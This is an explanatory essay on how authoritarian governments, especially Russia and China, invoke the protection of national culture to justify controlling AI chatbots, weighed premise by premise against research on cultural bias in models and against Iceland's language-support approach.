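# How authoritarian states use the protection of national culture to justify control of AI systems

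## Background: the claim to protect culture and the ways a chatbot can be controlled

Several governments that punish their critics say their rules on artificial intelligence protect a national culture, a religion or traditional values from foreign influence. In Russia, for example, the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on large AI models on 8 July 2026, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July. The law's principles include "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). Developers who want official status for a model will have to pass an assessment against those values, but the government had not yet set a procedure for it when Kuteynikov and Popovets analysed the law that October in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026).

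A cultural-protection claim is a government's claim that a rule on information protects the nation's culture, religion or values. Such a rule is a form of information control, which means any state measure that determines what people may publish, read or ask, including blocking, filtering, licensing and punishment. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* summarises the AI version of the claim as the view that societies should not have to accept Western values embedded in AI systems.

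Many people who dislike their government may still think that their culture is worth keeping and that foreign technology wears it down, but doubt that the state is the right guardian. One way to judge a rule is to look at what it requires or forbids. Requiring chatbots to get prayer times and polite forms of address right protects something that believers and speakers of the language care about, while forbidding them to discuss a minister's property protects the minister. Most real rules are vague enough to protect both culture and officials.

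### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one where rulers face no free electoral competition and where criticism of them brings punishment. The working guide here is the "Not Free" rating of Freedom House, an American nonprofit that scores countries each year on political rights (up to 40 points) and civil liberties (up to 60). It scores internet freedom separately, also out of 100. These are the current figures in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* for eleven countries on both sides of the line:

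| Country | Overall score | Overall status | Internet freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | Not Free | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Not Free | 25 |
| Iran | 10 | Not Free | 13 |
| Russia | 12 | Not Free | 17 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Not Free | 28 |
| Vietnam | 20 | Not Free | 22 |
| Turkey | 32 | Not Free | 31 |
| Pakistan | 32 | Partly Free | 27 |
| Singapore | 48 | Partly Free | 53 |
| Malaysia | 53 | Partly Free | 60 |
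| India | 62 | Partly Free | 51 |

There is little dispute about the countries at the top of this table, but those further down are harder to classify. Turkey and Pakistan have the same total score but different statuses, because Freedom House calculates status on a weighted scale and Pakistan does better on civil liberties. Yet Pakistan's internet score is low enough for a "Not Free" rating online. Singapore holds regular elections, but one party has dominated its politics since 1959. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) gives the country two out of four for the opposition's chance of gaining power through elections, and one out of four for free and independent media.

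Ratings differ on which countries are authoritarian. The *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from Sweden's V-Dem Institute, classes India, Hungary and Turkey as electoral autocracies, while Freedom House rates India and Hungary Partly Free. V-Dem's best estimate is 92 autocracies, but measurement error could change the classification of 21 "grey zone" countries, so the true number might be anywhere from 84 to 105. Ratings also change over time. Of the 59 countries rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 have dropped to Not Free and 9 have become Free, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Singapore, Malaysia, India and Pakistan are therefore borderline cases, and an argument that works only if they are authoritarian is weak.

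### The claim before AI

Politicians from two of those borderline countries led the best-known earlier debate. In the early 1990s Lee Kuan Yew, who had been Singapore's prime minister until 1990, and Mahathir Mohamad, then prime minister of Malaysia, argued that Asian societies put family, order and consensus ahead of the individual. They said Western governments should not hold Asia to a liberal idea of rights. The argument was politically timely because the Cold War was over, Western states had begun to tie aid and trade to human rights, and the United Nations had called a world conference on human rights for June 1993 in Vienna.

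Asian governments met in Bangkok that spring to prepare. In their Bangkok Declaration, they accepted that human rights are universal but added that states must bear in mind "national and regional particularities and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". They also stressed sovereignty and non-interference and opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. These other provisions would shield a government from outside criticism whatever its culture.

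In June, 171 states adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus. It kept the phrase about particularities almost word for word but added that states must promote and protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". Under this wording, culture may affect how a state carries out its obligations, but it does not release the state from them. Both sides could claim some success because the disputed phrase survived, and governments have continued to quote it.

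Critics also disputed the governments' claim to speak for their cultures. Asian nongovernmental organisations held their own meeting in Bangkok in 1993 and declared that cultural practices which violate universal rights, including women's rights, must not be tolerated. In 1994 Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader who later became president, answered Lee in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Kim argued that Asia had democratic traditions of its own, and pointed to Mencius, the ancient Chinese philosopher who held that a people may overthrow a ruler who governs badly. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1997 that Asia, with about 60 percent of the world's population, has no single set of values to defend. These objections show that the governments had selected the parts of long and conflicting traditions that favoured deference, though ordinary Singaporeans and Malaysians may still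 have valued order and family. The debate lost much of its force after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which weakened the idea that these values explained the region's growth.

Iran's leaders have presented the protection of culture as defence against the West. From the early 1990s Ali Khamenei, who had become supreme leader in 1989, spoke of a Western "cultural invasion" that would use films, music and fashion to do what armies could not. Parliament banned satellite dishes in 1995. As the internet spread, officials planned a National Information Network with servers inside the country, which some of them promoted as a "halal" internet. The network offers Iranians local messaging, search and video, and lets the state cut the foreign connection while banks and other domestic services keep working. The authorities did this for about a week in November 2019, prompted by protests that had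 begun over the price of fuel rather than by foreign culture. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) describes a wider effort by the most repressive governments to separate their people from the global internet, and finds that it has accelerated.

China defends its internet filtering, which foreigners call the Great Firewall, with a different argument, based on national sovereignty. A 2010 government white paper, *The Internet in China*, stated that the internet within Chinese territory is under Chinese sovereignty. In 2015 President Xi Jinping presented this as a principle for every country, under which each state may choose how to develop and regulate its own network. This argument does not depend on any premise about culture. It gives each state the right to regulate its network without specifying a purpose, which the claim to protect culture supplies. Russia's AI law combines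 the two by listing both technological independence and traditional values among its principles.

### How a chatbot's answer comes about

A chatbot is a large language model with some software around it. The model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can produce text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of Iran is", nearly all the probability falls on "Tehran". After "The president is a", it spreads over many continuations, and the training text largely determines which rank highest. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

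The model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts little by little to improve its predictions. It contains no stored list of answers to inspect.

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. They first train the model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. The later stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers and what it declines to answer. Developers give the model examples of good replies and reward the replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Post-training is the main source of refusals, in which the model openly states that it will not do what the user asked. It can also produce deflection, in which the model avoids or reframes the question without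 openly refusing.

### Five points of control

Suppose a user in an authoritarian state asks a chatbot for a poem that mocks the president. The state can influence the response at five points: the training data, post-training, filters, licensing and access.

A state can shape a chatbot's training data by blocking some sources and supplying approved collections of its own, so that the text contains plenty of praise for the president and hardly any ridicule. If a user asks for a poem mocking the president, the chatbot will probably still write one, because mocking verse about other people has the same form, but the poem will lack the nicknames and scandals that a citizen would recognise. The user may never notice the control, because the chatbot doesn't refuse the request. This control is imprecise, though. O'Shaughnessy (2023) points out in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About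 AI and Democratic Values* that the datasets are so large that engineers have little hope of keeping unwanted patterns out.

Post-training has a more visible effect. If the developer has trained the model on examples of refusing such requests, the user gets a polite apology. If the examples teach it to deflect, the user may get a cheerful poem about spring or a respectful one about the president's working day. This training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it, including one on a computer with no internet connection. But the training only makes these responses more likely, and a user who asks for a fable about a vain old lion may get roughly the poem they wanted.

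Filters are separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Some match keywords, and others are smaller AI models that classify text. For example, a filter may return a stock message when the president's name appears next to the word "mock", so the model never receives the request. When a filter checks answers, the first lines may appear on the screen and then vanish. A company can also place hidden instructions before every conversation. Both the filters and these instructions run on the company's servers and are separate from the model's weights.

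Licensing before release controls the poem indirectly. The state requires a model to pass a test before the public may use it, or before it may hold some official status, and the poem becomes one of many test questions. A developer whose model writes it has to change the data, the post-training or the filters. China already runs such tests. In Russia, under the scheme that Kuteynikov and Popovets describe, accredited laboratories would question a model and also try to get round its safeguards. Licensing thus moves the work of censorship to the company, and a company that cannot tell exactly what is forbidden has good reason to block much more than the rules require.

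The last point is access, which the state controls by ordering network operators to block a foreign chatbot. The page then fails to load, and the user cannot get the poem or any recipe, translation or homework answer from that chatbot. Someone who gets around the block, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, reaches the chatbot as its foreign developer made it.

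A tester can sometimes work out which control was responsible. If a copy of the model running on the tester's own machine writes the poem and the company's app does not, the company's filters or hidden instructions are the likely cause. If both refuse, post-training is the more likely cause. Thin training data is the hardest cause to demonstrate, because a model may write a dull poem for other reasons.

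Developers also use the same tools for localisation, which means adapting a model or chatbot to one country's language, law and customs. A developer who wants a chatbot to use Vietnamese forms of address correctly will add Vietnamese text to the training data and adjust the post-training. So we can infer more about motive from what is controlled than from the fact that controls exist. If the poem mocked a prophet instead of the president, many believers with no affection for the government would want the chatbot to decline. A ban on mocking the president has no such obvious support outside the government, unless the state defines respect for authority as part of the tradition, as the advocates of Asian values more or less did.

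### Why a chatbot is harder to censor than a website

A web page is the same for everyone who opens it, so a censor can read it once and then decide whether to block the address or order the owner to delete the text. A chatbot generates its answers only when someone asks, and it can give different answers to the same question. Because the number of possible questions is also unlimited, a censor can only test a sample and infer the rest, and a model that passes 2,000 test questions may still fail the next one.

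In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that ran into this problem. The draft required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values", the Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve values, and banned content that contributes to subverting state power. O'Shaughnessy argued that no developer could guarantee that a chatbot would comply, and that techniques for doing so might be many years away. The regulator would therefore have had to read the draft literally and all but prohibit chatbots, or read it loosely and let some forbidden content through. O'Shaughnessy also saw a hint of flexibility in the three months the draft gave developers to correct output that broke the rules. China has not taken the literal reading, since its companies now make models that developers in other countries build on.

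Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes censorship harder. A person can then run the model at home, with no company server that a state could block, no filter, and no record of the questions. Someone with a little skill can also train the model further to remove many of its refusals. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes and fits on a phone. A model with 32 billion takes up about 64 gigabytes, but compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to about 16, which a good desktop computer can handle. Most households still lack the hardware to run the largest models.

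Model weights are easy to copy across borders, and they reflect their makers' decisions. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also built on Qwen. The Russian companies trained these models further, but they started with models whose training text someone in China had selected. A firewall does not solve this problem for a state that wants to keep out foreign influence. The state can block sites that distribute weights and forbid banks and ministries to use unapproved models, but once someone has the file, it can only punish people for sharing what the model writes.

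## The argument for protecting a culture from foreign AI, premise by premise

Officials seldom spell out why a state must protect its culture from foreign AI. A careful defender could set the argument out as five premises:

1. Foreign models carry the values of the societies that made them.
2. Wide use of these models will displace local values.
3. A people has a legitimate interest in keeping its culture.
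4. The government may define that culture.
5. Controlling models' answers is a necessary and proportionate way to protect it.

If all five premises hold, the government is entitled to control the answers that chatbots give its citizens. Anyone who rejects even one can resist that conclusion. Researchers can measure whether models lean towards foreign values, but they can't establish through a survey that a government has the right to define a culture.

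### Who makes the argument

Russia's leaders have made the argument most openly, often at AI Journey, a conference that the state-controlled bank Sber holds in Moscow every year. On 24 November 2023 Putin warned there that AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic". He complained that Western search engines and generative models "sometimes simply ignore and cancel Russian culture" because they do creative tasks using only English-language data (Newsday, 2023). As a remedy, he proposed Russian models based on traditional values and the languages of all of Russia's peoples (Meduza, *‘Cancellation in the digital space’*, 2023).

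Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, argued at a technology forum in Almaty, Kazakhstan, on 2 February 2024 that an AI system's way of thinking depends on its training data and "reflects the specifics of the country of origin", according to TASS's *Russia’s GigaChat, Western ChatGPT reflect divergent worldviews* (2024). He said that ChatGPT and Sber's chatbot, GigaChat, therefore had "a different understanding of good and evil".

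RIA Novosti's *Путин* (2026) quotes Putin's argument, made on 26 November 2026, that a model trained on other people's values suggests them to millions of users without their noticing and so forms their "value code". According to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026), he wanted Russia to train its models on Russian values, and called this a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking". His aim was to preserve the country's identity and also to prove the advantage of its values. A country can preserve its culture without proving that the culture is better than others, so the second aim needs its own justification.

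Chinese leaders rely more on sovereignty when they address other countries. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. That principle would protect any political order, whatever the local culture. The cultural argument is more explicit at home. China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since 1 July 2026, aims to build a single national identity, and one of its articles mentions AI.

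### The values in models' answers

A model's "values" are patterns in its answers, such as a tendency to advise users to put a career before their parents' wishes. Researchers often look for these patterns by comparing a model's answers with responses to the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the survey's latest wave reached 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022.

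Most researchers who make such comparisons ask the model the survey questions directly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on behalf of imagined users from ten countries. The ten dilemmas included an arranged marriage, an eldest child who wants to move abroad, and a manager who is wrong. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). To find the gap between an answer and the values of the user's country, Jeripity Venkata subtracted a score calculated from that country's survey results. On whether a woman should keep her career after marriage, for instance, India's survey score was 2.08, so an answer that scored 3.9 had a gap of +1.82.

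On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local survey results. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Across topics, it was widest for women's careers and arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points. Most prompts named the user's country or used its language, so the models usually leaned this way even when the prompt gave a clue to where the user came from.

The models' advice did not lean individualist on every question. On whether to challenge a manager, it was slightly more deferential than the surveys would predict. Japan's overall gap was −0.43, meaning the models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than Japanese survey answers would suggest, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data. Germany's gap was +0.68, not much smaller than India's, so the models' advice is also more individualist than the views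 of many Westerners.

These numbers are rough because the two AI judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.575) and each dilemma was compared with a single survey item. People's survey answers may also differ from the advice they would give in a particular case. For example, a Nigerian who tells an interviewer that children should be obedient may still advise a niece to take the job abroad.

If models took their values from the country that built them, Chinese models should answer survey questions as Chinese people do. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers ten survey questions. They plotted the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a widely used chart of national cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values.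 The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which cover tolerance and a say in public decisions.

Nguyen and Ahmad placed ten models on the map, four of them Chinese, and all ten landed in the self-expression half. They could not place two other models, which had refused too many questions. One of these was AceGPT, which its developers had trained on Arabic text for Arabic speakers, and which refused to answer the question about national pride.

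Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how far such results depend on chance and wording. They repeated each question, reworded the instructions and calculated a ratio for every pair of model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The numerator adds the spread over repeated runs to the spread over rewordings, and the denominator is the spread between different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models, which was true for 49 of 117 pairs, or 42 percent. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

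Because of the noise, we can't safely say that one chatbot is more "Chinese" or more "American" than another. The noise weakens the finding of a shared leaning less, because the ratio compares models with one another and not with human populations. If every model leans the same way, the denominator is small and the ratio is large. A more serious limitation is that Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, and most of their models were small. A large Chinese model might answer differently in Chinese.

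The evidence supports a weaker premise than Mishustin's. On marriage and women's careers, widely used models lean towards individualism, and people in Lagos or Delhi can reasonably call their advice foreign. But a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict this leaning, and building a model locally doesn't remove it. The full title of *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) states that even regional models lack cultural alignment. Politics is different because developers may deliberately choose sources such as state media and train models to refuse certain requests.

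### Whether use changes people

A chatbot's advice may reflect a foreign culture without influencing the people who use it. Researchers have begun to test whether such advice does influence people, in experiments lasting minutes or hours.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The others read a fixed AI-generated text. Everyone then completed a standard values questionnaire. Those who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals, especially achievement and power, relative to duties towards others. The shift was between a third and a half of a standard deviation, and participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose values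 would shift. This fits Putin's claim that the influence goes unnoticed. But by the next task, which people did without AI, the shift had shrunk to almost nothing.

Language may be easier to influence than values. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to an imaginary boss in their own language. Each wrote one email alone, one with a blunt AI draft and one with an apologetic, politely hedged AI draft. Without AI, the Japanese employees wrote more politely and apologised more than the Americans. With AI, both groups moved towards the style of the draft, and they moved furthest when that style was foreign to them. The researchers chose drafts that contrasted as much as possible in style, so everyday effects are probably smaller. People also often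 accept a draft because they are in a hurry, and doing so may not change how they think they should address a boss.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment in which some of the 118 Indian and American participants received AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Western styles and saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians. Sakai and colleagues report that Indians accepted 25 percent of the suggestions and Americans 19 percent.

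None of these experiments shows a society losing its values. To show that, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users for years and separate the effect of chatbots from that of television, schooling, migration and money. The worry is still reasonable, since small influences could add up when people consult the same few models every day. But Putin presents the displacement of values on a national scale as a fact when it is still a conjecture.

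Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks when the chatbot had instructions to change them. Neutral chats had no effect. If that result holds more widely, a state that trains a chatbot to instil approved values may influence its citizens more than a foreign company whose model has an unintended bias.

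### The interest in keeping a culture, and who shares it

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argued in 1989 that the collapse of a culture harms its members as individuals, because they choose how to live from among the options that the culture makes meaningful to them. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected in 1992 that many people live well on fragments of several cultures, and that a culture which outsiders or officials preserve by force is no longer a living one. Waldron's objection is a good reason not to keep a culture from changing, but it doesn't count against a grandmother's wish to talk to her grandchildren in her own language.

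Small-language communities act on this interest without asking a government to control chatbots. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, invited people to record themselves reading Māori sentences so that it could build speech recognition for the language. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster then refused to give the recordings to large technology companies and wrote a licence that reserves them for projects that benefit Māori. The licence does not limit what Māori people may ask ChatGPT.

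Scholars who study AI as a form of colonialism take a similar position. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing* calls the pull on Indian writers "AI colonialism" and urges developers to correct the bias before more of this writing becomes training data. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac want developers to learn from the communities their systems affect. In *The Moral Lighthouse*, Bąk (2025) offers ideas such as *kesejahteraan*, an Indonesian word for well-being, and *kotahitanga*, a Māori word for unity, as alternatives to the outlook of a few rich technology owners. Afruturist complains in *Who Defines "Good" and "Evil" in AI* that definitions of harm come from the United States, the European Union and China, and that Africans rarely take part in setting them.

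All these writers would agree with Putin that models carry foreign values, that this may weaken local cultures, and that people may want to prevent it. But they mainly object to a few powerful people deciding for everyone else. Giving that decision to a ministry that nobody can vote out would move the power to another small group.

### The government's authority to define a culture

A defender can reply that somebody has to decide what counts as the national culture. Every government chooses official languages, sets school curricula and pays for museums. If it leaves chatbots unregulated, companies in California or Hangzhou will make similar decisions by default, and a national government at least knows the country. In a democracy this reply has some force, because voters who dislike the official version of their culture can replace the people who wrote it.

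Without that check, officials can define a culture selectively, as Amartya Sen's objection to "Asian values" shows. Sen collected Asian thinkers and rulers whom the advocates of Asian values had passed over. Ashoka, an Indian emperor of the third century BC, told his subjects to honour one another's sects. Akbar, the Mughal emperor, defended religious tolerance in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still burning heretics in Europe. Even Confucius, whom defenders of obedience liked to cite, advised a follower to tell a prince the truth although it might offend. Sen also pointed out that the West has authoritarian thinkers, such as Plato. He concluded that ministers and officials have no monopoly on interpreting a culture, which includes its dissidents too.

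*Fluent but Foreign* notes that critics also fault researchers' maps of national values for treating each country as culturally uniform. A chatbot tuned to the average Russian's values will satisfy neither a liberal student in Yekaterinburg nor a devout Muslim in Grozny.

China's Ethnic Unity Law is a hard test of a government's authority over culture, because it applies to peoples with their own languages and religions. The state recognises 55 ethnic minorities besides the Han majority, including Tibetans, Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Mongols. Dang (2026), in *China*, reports that the National People's Congress approved the law on 12 March 2026 by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions. Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, presents the final text alongside two earlier drafts. The preamble describes the Chinese nation as one great people with more than 5,000 years of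 civilisation, whose ethnic groups have together created a splendid Chinese culture.

The resulting duties apply to both schools and homes. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) explain in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that schools must use Mandarin as the basic language of instruction and that parents may not instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. CounterVortex's *China* reports that authorities must also teach "correct views" of history, culture and religion, and that parents must bring up their children to "love the Chinese Communist Party". Because the party was founded in 1921, love for it can hardly be part of a 5,000-year-old inheritance.

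Article 31, which mentions AI, includes a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity. Yet the models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. Lopez found that the state has built up data in minority languages, but that this progress has not reached the commercial models people use. Kazakh speakers who wanted a chatbot to be decent in their own language would therefore have gained little so far from the law, which also requires their children's schools to teach in another language.

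Defenders of the law emphasise equality. Beijing Review, a state magazine, presents the law as a guarantee of minority rights and of common prosperity for all 56 ethnic groups. Chen Xiaoyan, a member of China's main political advisory body, called it "a valuable model for other countries". The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Global Implications of China’s “Ethnic Unity” Law* quotes this remark to dispute it. In 2021 Xi Jinping compared Chinese culture to the trunk of a tree and the cultures of the ethnic groups to its branches and leaves, which flourish only if the trunk is strong. The best version of this defence is that a Tibetan child who speaks fluent Mandarin can attend any university and work anywhere in China, and that democracies such as France also have a single national language. The law also promotes the digitalisation of minority languages.

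In Manila Bulletin's *China adopts an ethnic unity law that critics say will cement assimilation* (2026), Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch answers that a truly inclusive policy "does not preclude the ability of children to speak two languages". The comparison with France also fails because the two states treat dissent differently. Breton speakers may campaign against French language policy, sue the state and run for office on the issue. Dang reports that critics of the Chinese law fear the authorities will treat demands for cultural autonomy as separatism. The law can make even people outside China liable for undermining ethnic unity.

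The argument also has a consistency problem. A Tibetan could make the same case against Mandarin chatbots that Putin makes against Western ones. Other people's values shaped them, wide use may displace Tibetan values, and Tibetans have an interest in keeping their culture. If the argument is about protecting peoples, it applies to Tibetans as much as to Russians. But the Ethnic Unity Law gives the decision to Beijing, which makes sense only if the argument is about states.

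### Whether control is necessary

Even a government that defined the national culture fairly would have to show that controlling chatbots protects it and that a milder measure would not be enough. Human rights lawyers have a formal test of necessity for such cases, but some of the difficulties are obvious without it.

Controlling a model's developer does not reliably give the model local values, as the results for Chinese models and AceGPT suggest. Controlling its political answers does even less to protect culture. A model that refuses to discuss a minister's property may still tell a young woman in Kazan to ignore her parents' wishes and follow her own.

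Milder measures exist, and Putin proposed one in November 2026. According to Kommersant, he called on scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more of their collections so that developers can train Russian models on them. That adds Russian culture to chatbots without removing anything. RT's *Путин* (2026) reports that in the same speech he insisted that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, which is a much larger power.

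Users can change a model's answers considerably on their own. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, adding a sentence such as "I am from India" made answers markedly more collectivist, although the comparison is imperfect because its baseline came only from American prompts. Sakai and colleagues had three models write emails, and all three wrote much more indirectly when instructed in Japanese than in English. Neither remedy closes the gap, but both take almost no effort and leave the choice to the user.

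A defender still has one good reply, which is that a language is a shared good that individual choices can destroy even if nobody wants that. Each Icelander or Estonian may sensibly use English with a chatbot because it works better. People then write less of their homework and fewer office letters in Icelandic or Estonian, though nearly all speakers want their language to survive. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it can justify public money, rules that require phones to offer an assistant in the local language, or quotas like those that make radio stations play local music. It cannot justify a ban on criticism of officials, because a well-written Russian text about a corrupt governor does not harm the Russian language.

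The history of Russia's policy gives some reason to doubt that culture was the main concern. Small Wars Journal's *AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026), by the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva, traces the policy to December 2011, when tens of thousands of people in Moscow protested against fraud in parliamentary elections. In Varfolomeeva's account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of overthrowing governments, and by 2014 Russia's military doctrine listed attempts to undermine "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" among the threats to the country. The account draws partly on articles in the defence ministry's journal, which are better evidence of what officers think than of why a president acts, and it leaves open whether anyone coordinates the policy as a whole. A policy that began as a defence of the government may also protect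 things that believers value, but its origin makes it more important to check what each rule covers.

### Signs that separate the two aims

Judging a rule requires asking who defined the culture it claims to protect and what happens to members of that culture who dispute the definition. A definition that came out of argument among writers, clergy, teachers and minority groups has a better claim to be the people's own than a list issued by decree. A Tibetan teacher who wants lessons in Tibetan is arguing about Tibetan culture as a member of it, and a rule that treats the teacher as a threat to unity protects something other than Tibetan culture.

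The treatment of officials is usually the most telling sign, because a ban on mocking them, unlike a ban on mocking a prophet, isn't based on a belief that exists independently of the state. The last check is whether the government tried milder measures first. A government that starts by blocking foreign AI, and has never funded a dictionary, a speech archive or a decent translation tool, has skipped the measures that would most help speakers of the language. A rule that fails one of these checks may still do some good, but culture is a poor explanation for a rule that fails all four.

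Iceland, a democracy of about 390,000 people, shows the signs of a country whose real aim is to protect its culture. Icelanders worried that their children would speak English to their devices because the devices did not understand Icelandic. From 2019 the government paid for a programme to develop speech recognition, translation and spell-checking, and the developers released the results under open licences. In 2022 President Guðni Jóhannesson led a delegation to OpenAI, which then worked with Miðeind, a language technology firm in Reykjavík, to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. About 40 volunteers corrected and ranked the model's answers, a form of post-training.

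Parliament had made Icelandic the national language by law in 2011, and voters could have replaced the politicians responsible. Icelanders publicly debate what counts as good Icelandic, including whether to drop the masculine forms traditionally used for mixed groups. The language programme does not protect officials from criticism, and users can ask GPT-4, which now writes better Icelandic, for a rude verse about the prime minister. The programme relies entirely on milder means.

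Iceland does use compulsion in one area of its culture, first names. A state committee decides whether new names fit the grammar, and for years the authorities refused to register a girl as Blær because they considered the name masculine. She sued, and in January 2013 a Reykjavík court ruled that she could keep it. Members of parliament have since proposed abolishing the committee.

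## How cultural values are written into AI law: Russia, Vietnam, the Gulf states and Iran

Iceland's rule on first names is fairly definite, because a grammarian can say whether a name takes Icelandic endings and the registry rejects names that don't. Cultural clauses in AI laws are usually vague about what complies, so their force depends mainly on what happens when a system doesn't. These clauses commonly take four forms.

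The weakest kind of provision is a statement of principle. The law says that AI should respect national values, but it sets no test for compliance and no penalty for violations. An official may still cite the principle when interpreting another rule, and a ministry may later write regulations that specify what it requires.

A condition is stronger because the developer must convince the state that a model respects the values before it can get money, data, public contracts or an official label. A developer can refuse and go without these benefits, but refusing becomes harder as more of the market depends on the label.

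A content ban applies to companies even if they seek nothing from the state. They must stop their chatbots from producing material that offends official values, or face a penalty. China's rules on core socialist values and Russia's law on films that "discredit" traditional values are both bans of this kind.

The strongest form is a ground for exclusion, which lets the state keep a foreign system out altogether.

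### Russia's list of values

President Putin signed Decree No. 809 on 9 November 2022. It lists 17 "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, high moral ideals, a strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples. It credits Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Judaism with shaping these values, and gives Orthodox Christianity a special role.

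*Consolidation of traditional values in the legislation of Russia*, a legal study, calls the list an innovation because earlier Russian legislation had not directly listed moral values. It describes the decree as part of a search for "national identity" that began with the constitutional reform of 2020.

Most Russians, and most people elsewhere, would probably accept most of the list, but its values can conflict. If a conscript asks a chatbot whether to refuse to fight, mercy and life are reasons to refuse, while service to the Fatherland is a reason to fight. The decree doesn't rank its values, so in practice an official has to choose between them.

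The decree's purpose is clearer. Its first point classifies it as a strategic planning document in the field of national security. It names threats to traditional values, including the actions of the United States and other "unfriendly" states, some transnational corporations and some people inside Russia. Such a document directs state bodies and creates no offence that a software company could commit, but ministries can attach consequences to it. The Ministry of Culture, for instance, has issued guidelines for judging projects that seek state support by how well they fit the policy on traditional values. The AI law later used the same method.

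### The draft of March 2026

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a general AI bill on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. The bill covered people and companies that developed, ran or used AI in the country, except for uses in defence, state security and law enforcement. Its seven principles, as summarised by the law firm KKMP (2026), included human rights, technological independence and respect for traditional values. Under the bill, the government would also have named a body to assess whether AI met "value criteria".

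Stricter provisions would have limited state information systems and important state-owned critical infrastructure to "trusted" models from an official register. To enter the register, a model would have needed security approval from the Federal Security Service (FSB) and from FSTEC, the agency that sets technical standards for protecting information. It would also have had to process data only in Russia and meet quality requirements for its sector.

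The owner of any AI service would have had to build in mechanisms limiting the creation of material that violates Russian law. This would in effect have been a broad content ban, since Russian law has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022.

The bill also allowed legislation to ban or restrict "cross-border" AI, meaning technology whose creation or use involves two or more countries. ChatGPT fits that definition because an American company makes it and Russians use it. In KKMP's summary, this provision does not mention values, but Small Wars Journal describes the bill as a proposal to restrict ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the ground of protecting values.

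The draft also placed severe demands on Russian developers. A model could count as sovereign or national only if Russian citizens and companies carried out every stage of its development in Russia, using datasets that Russians had compiled there.

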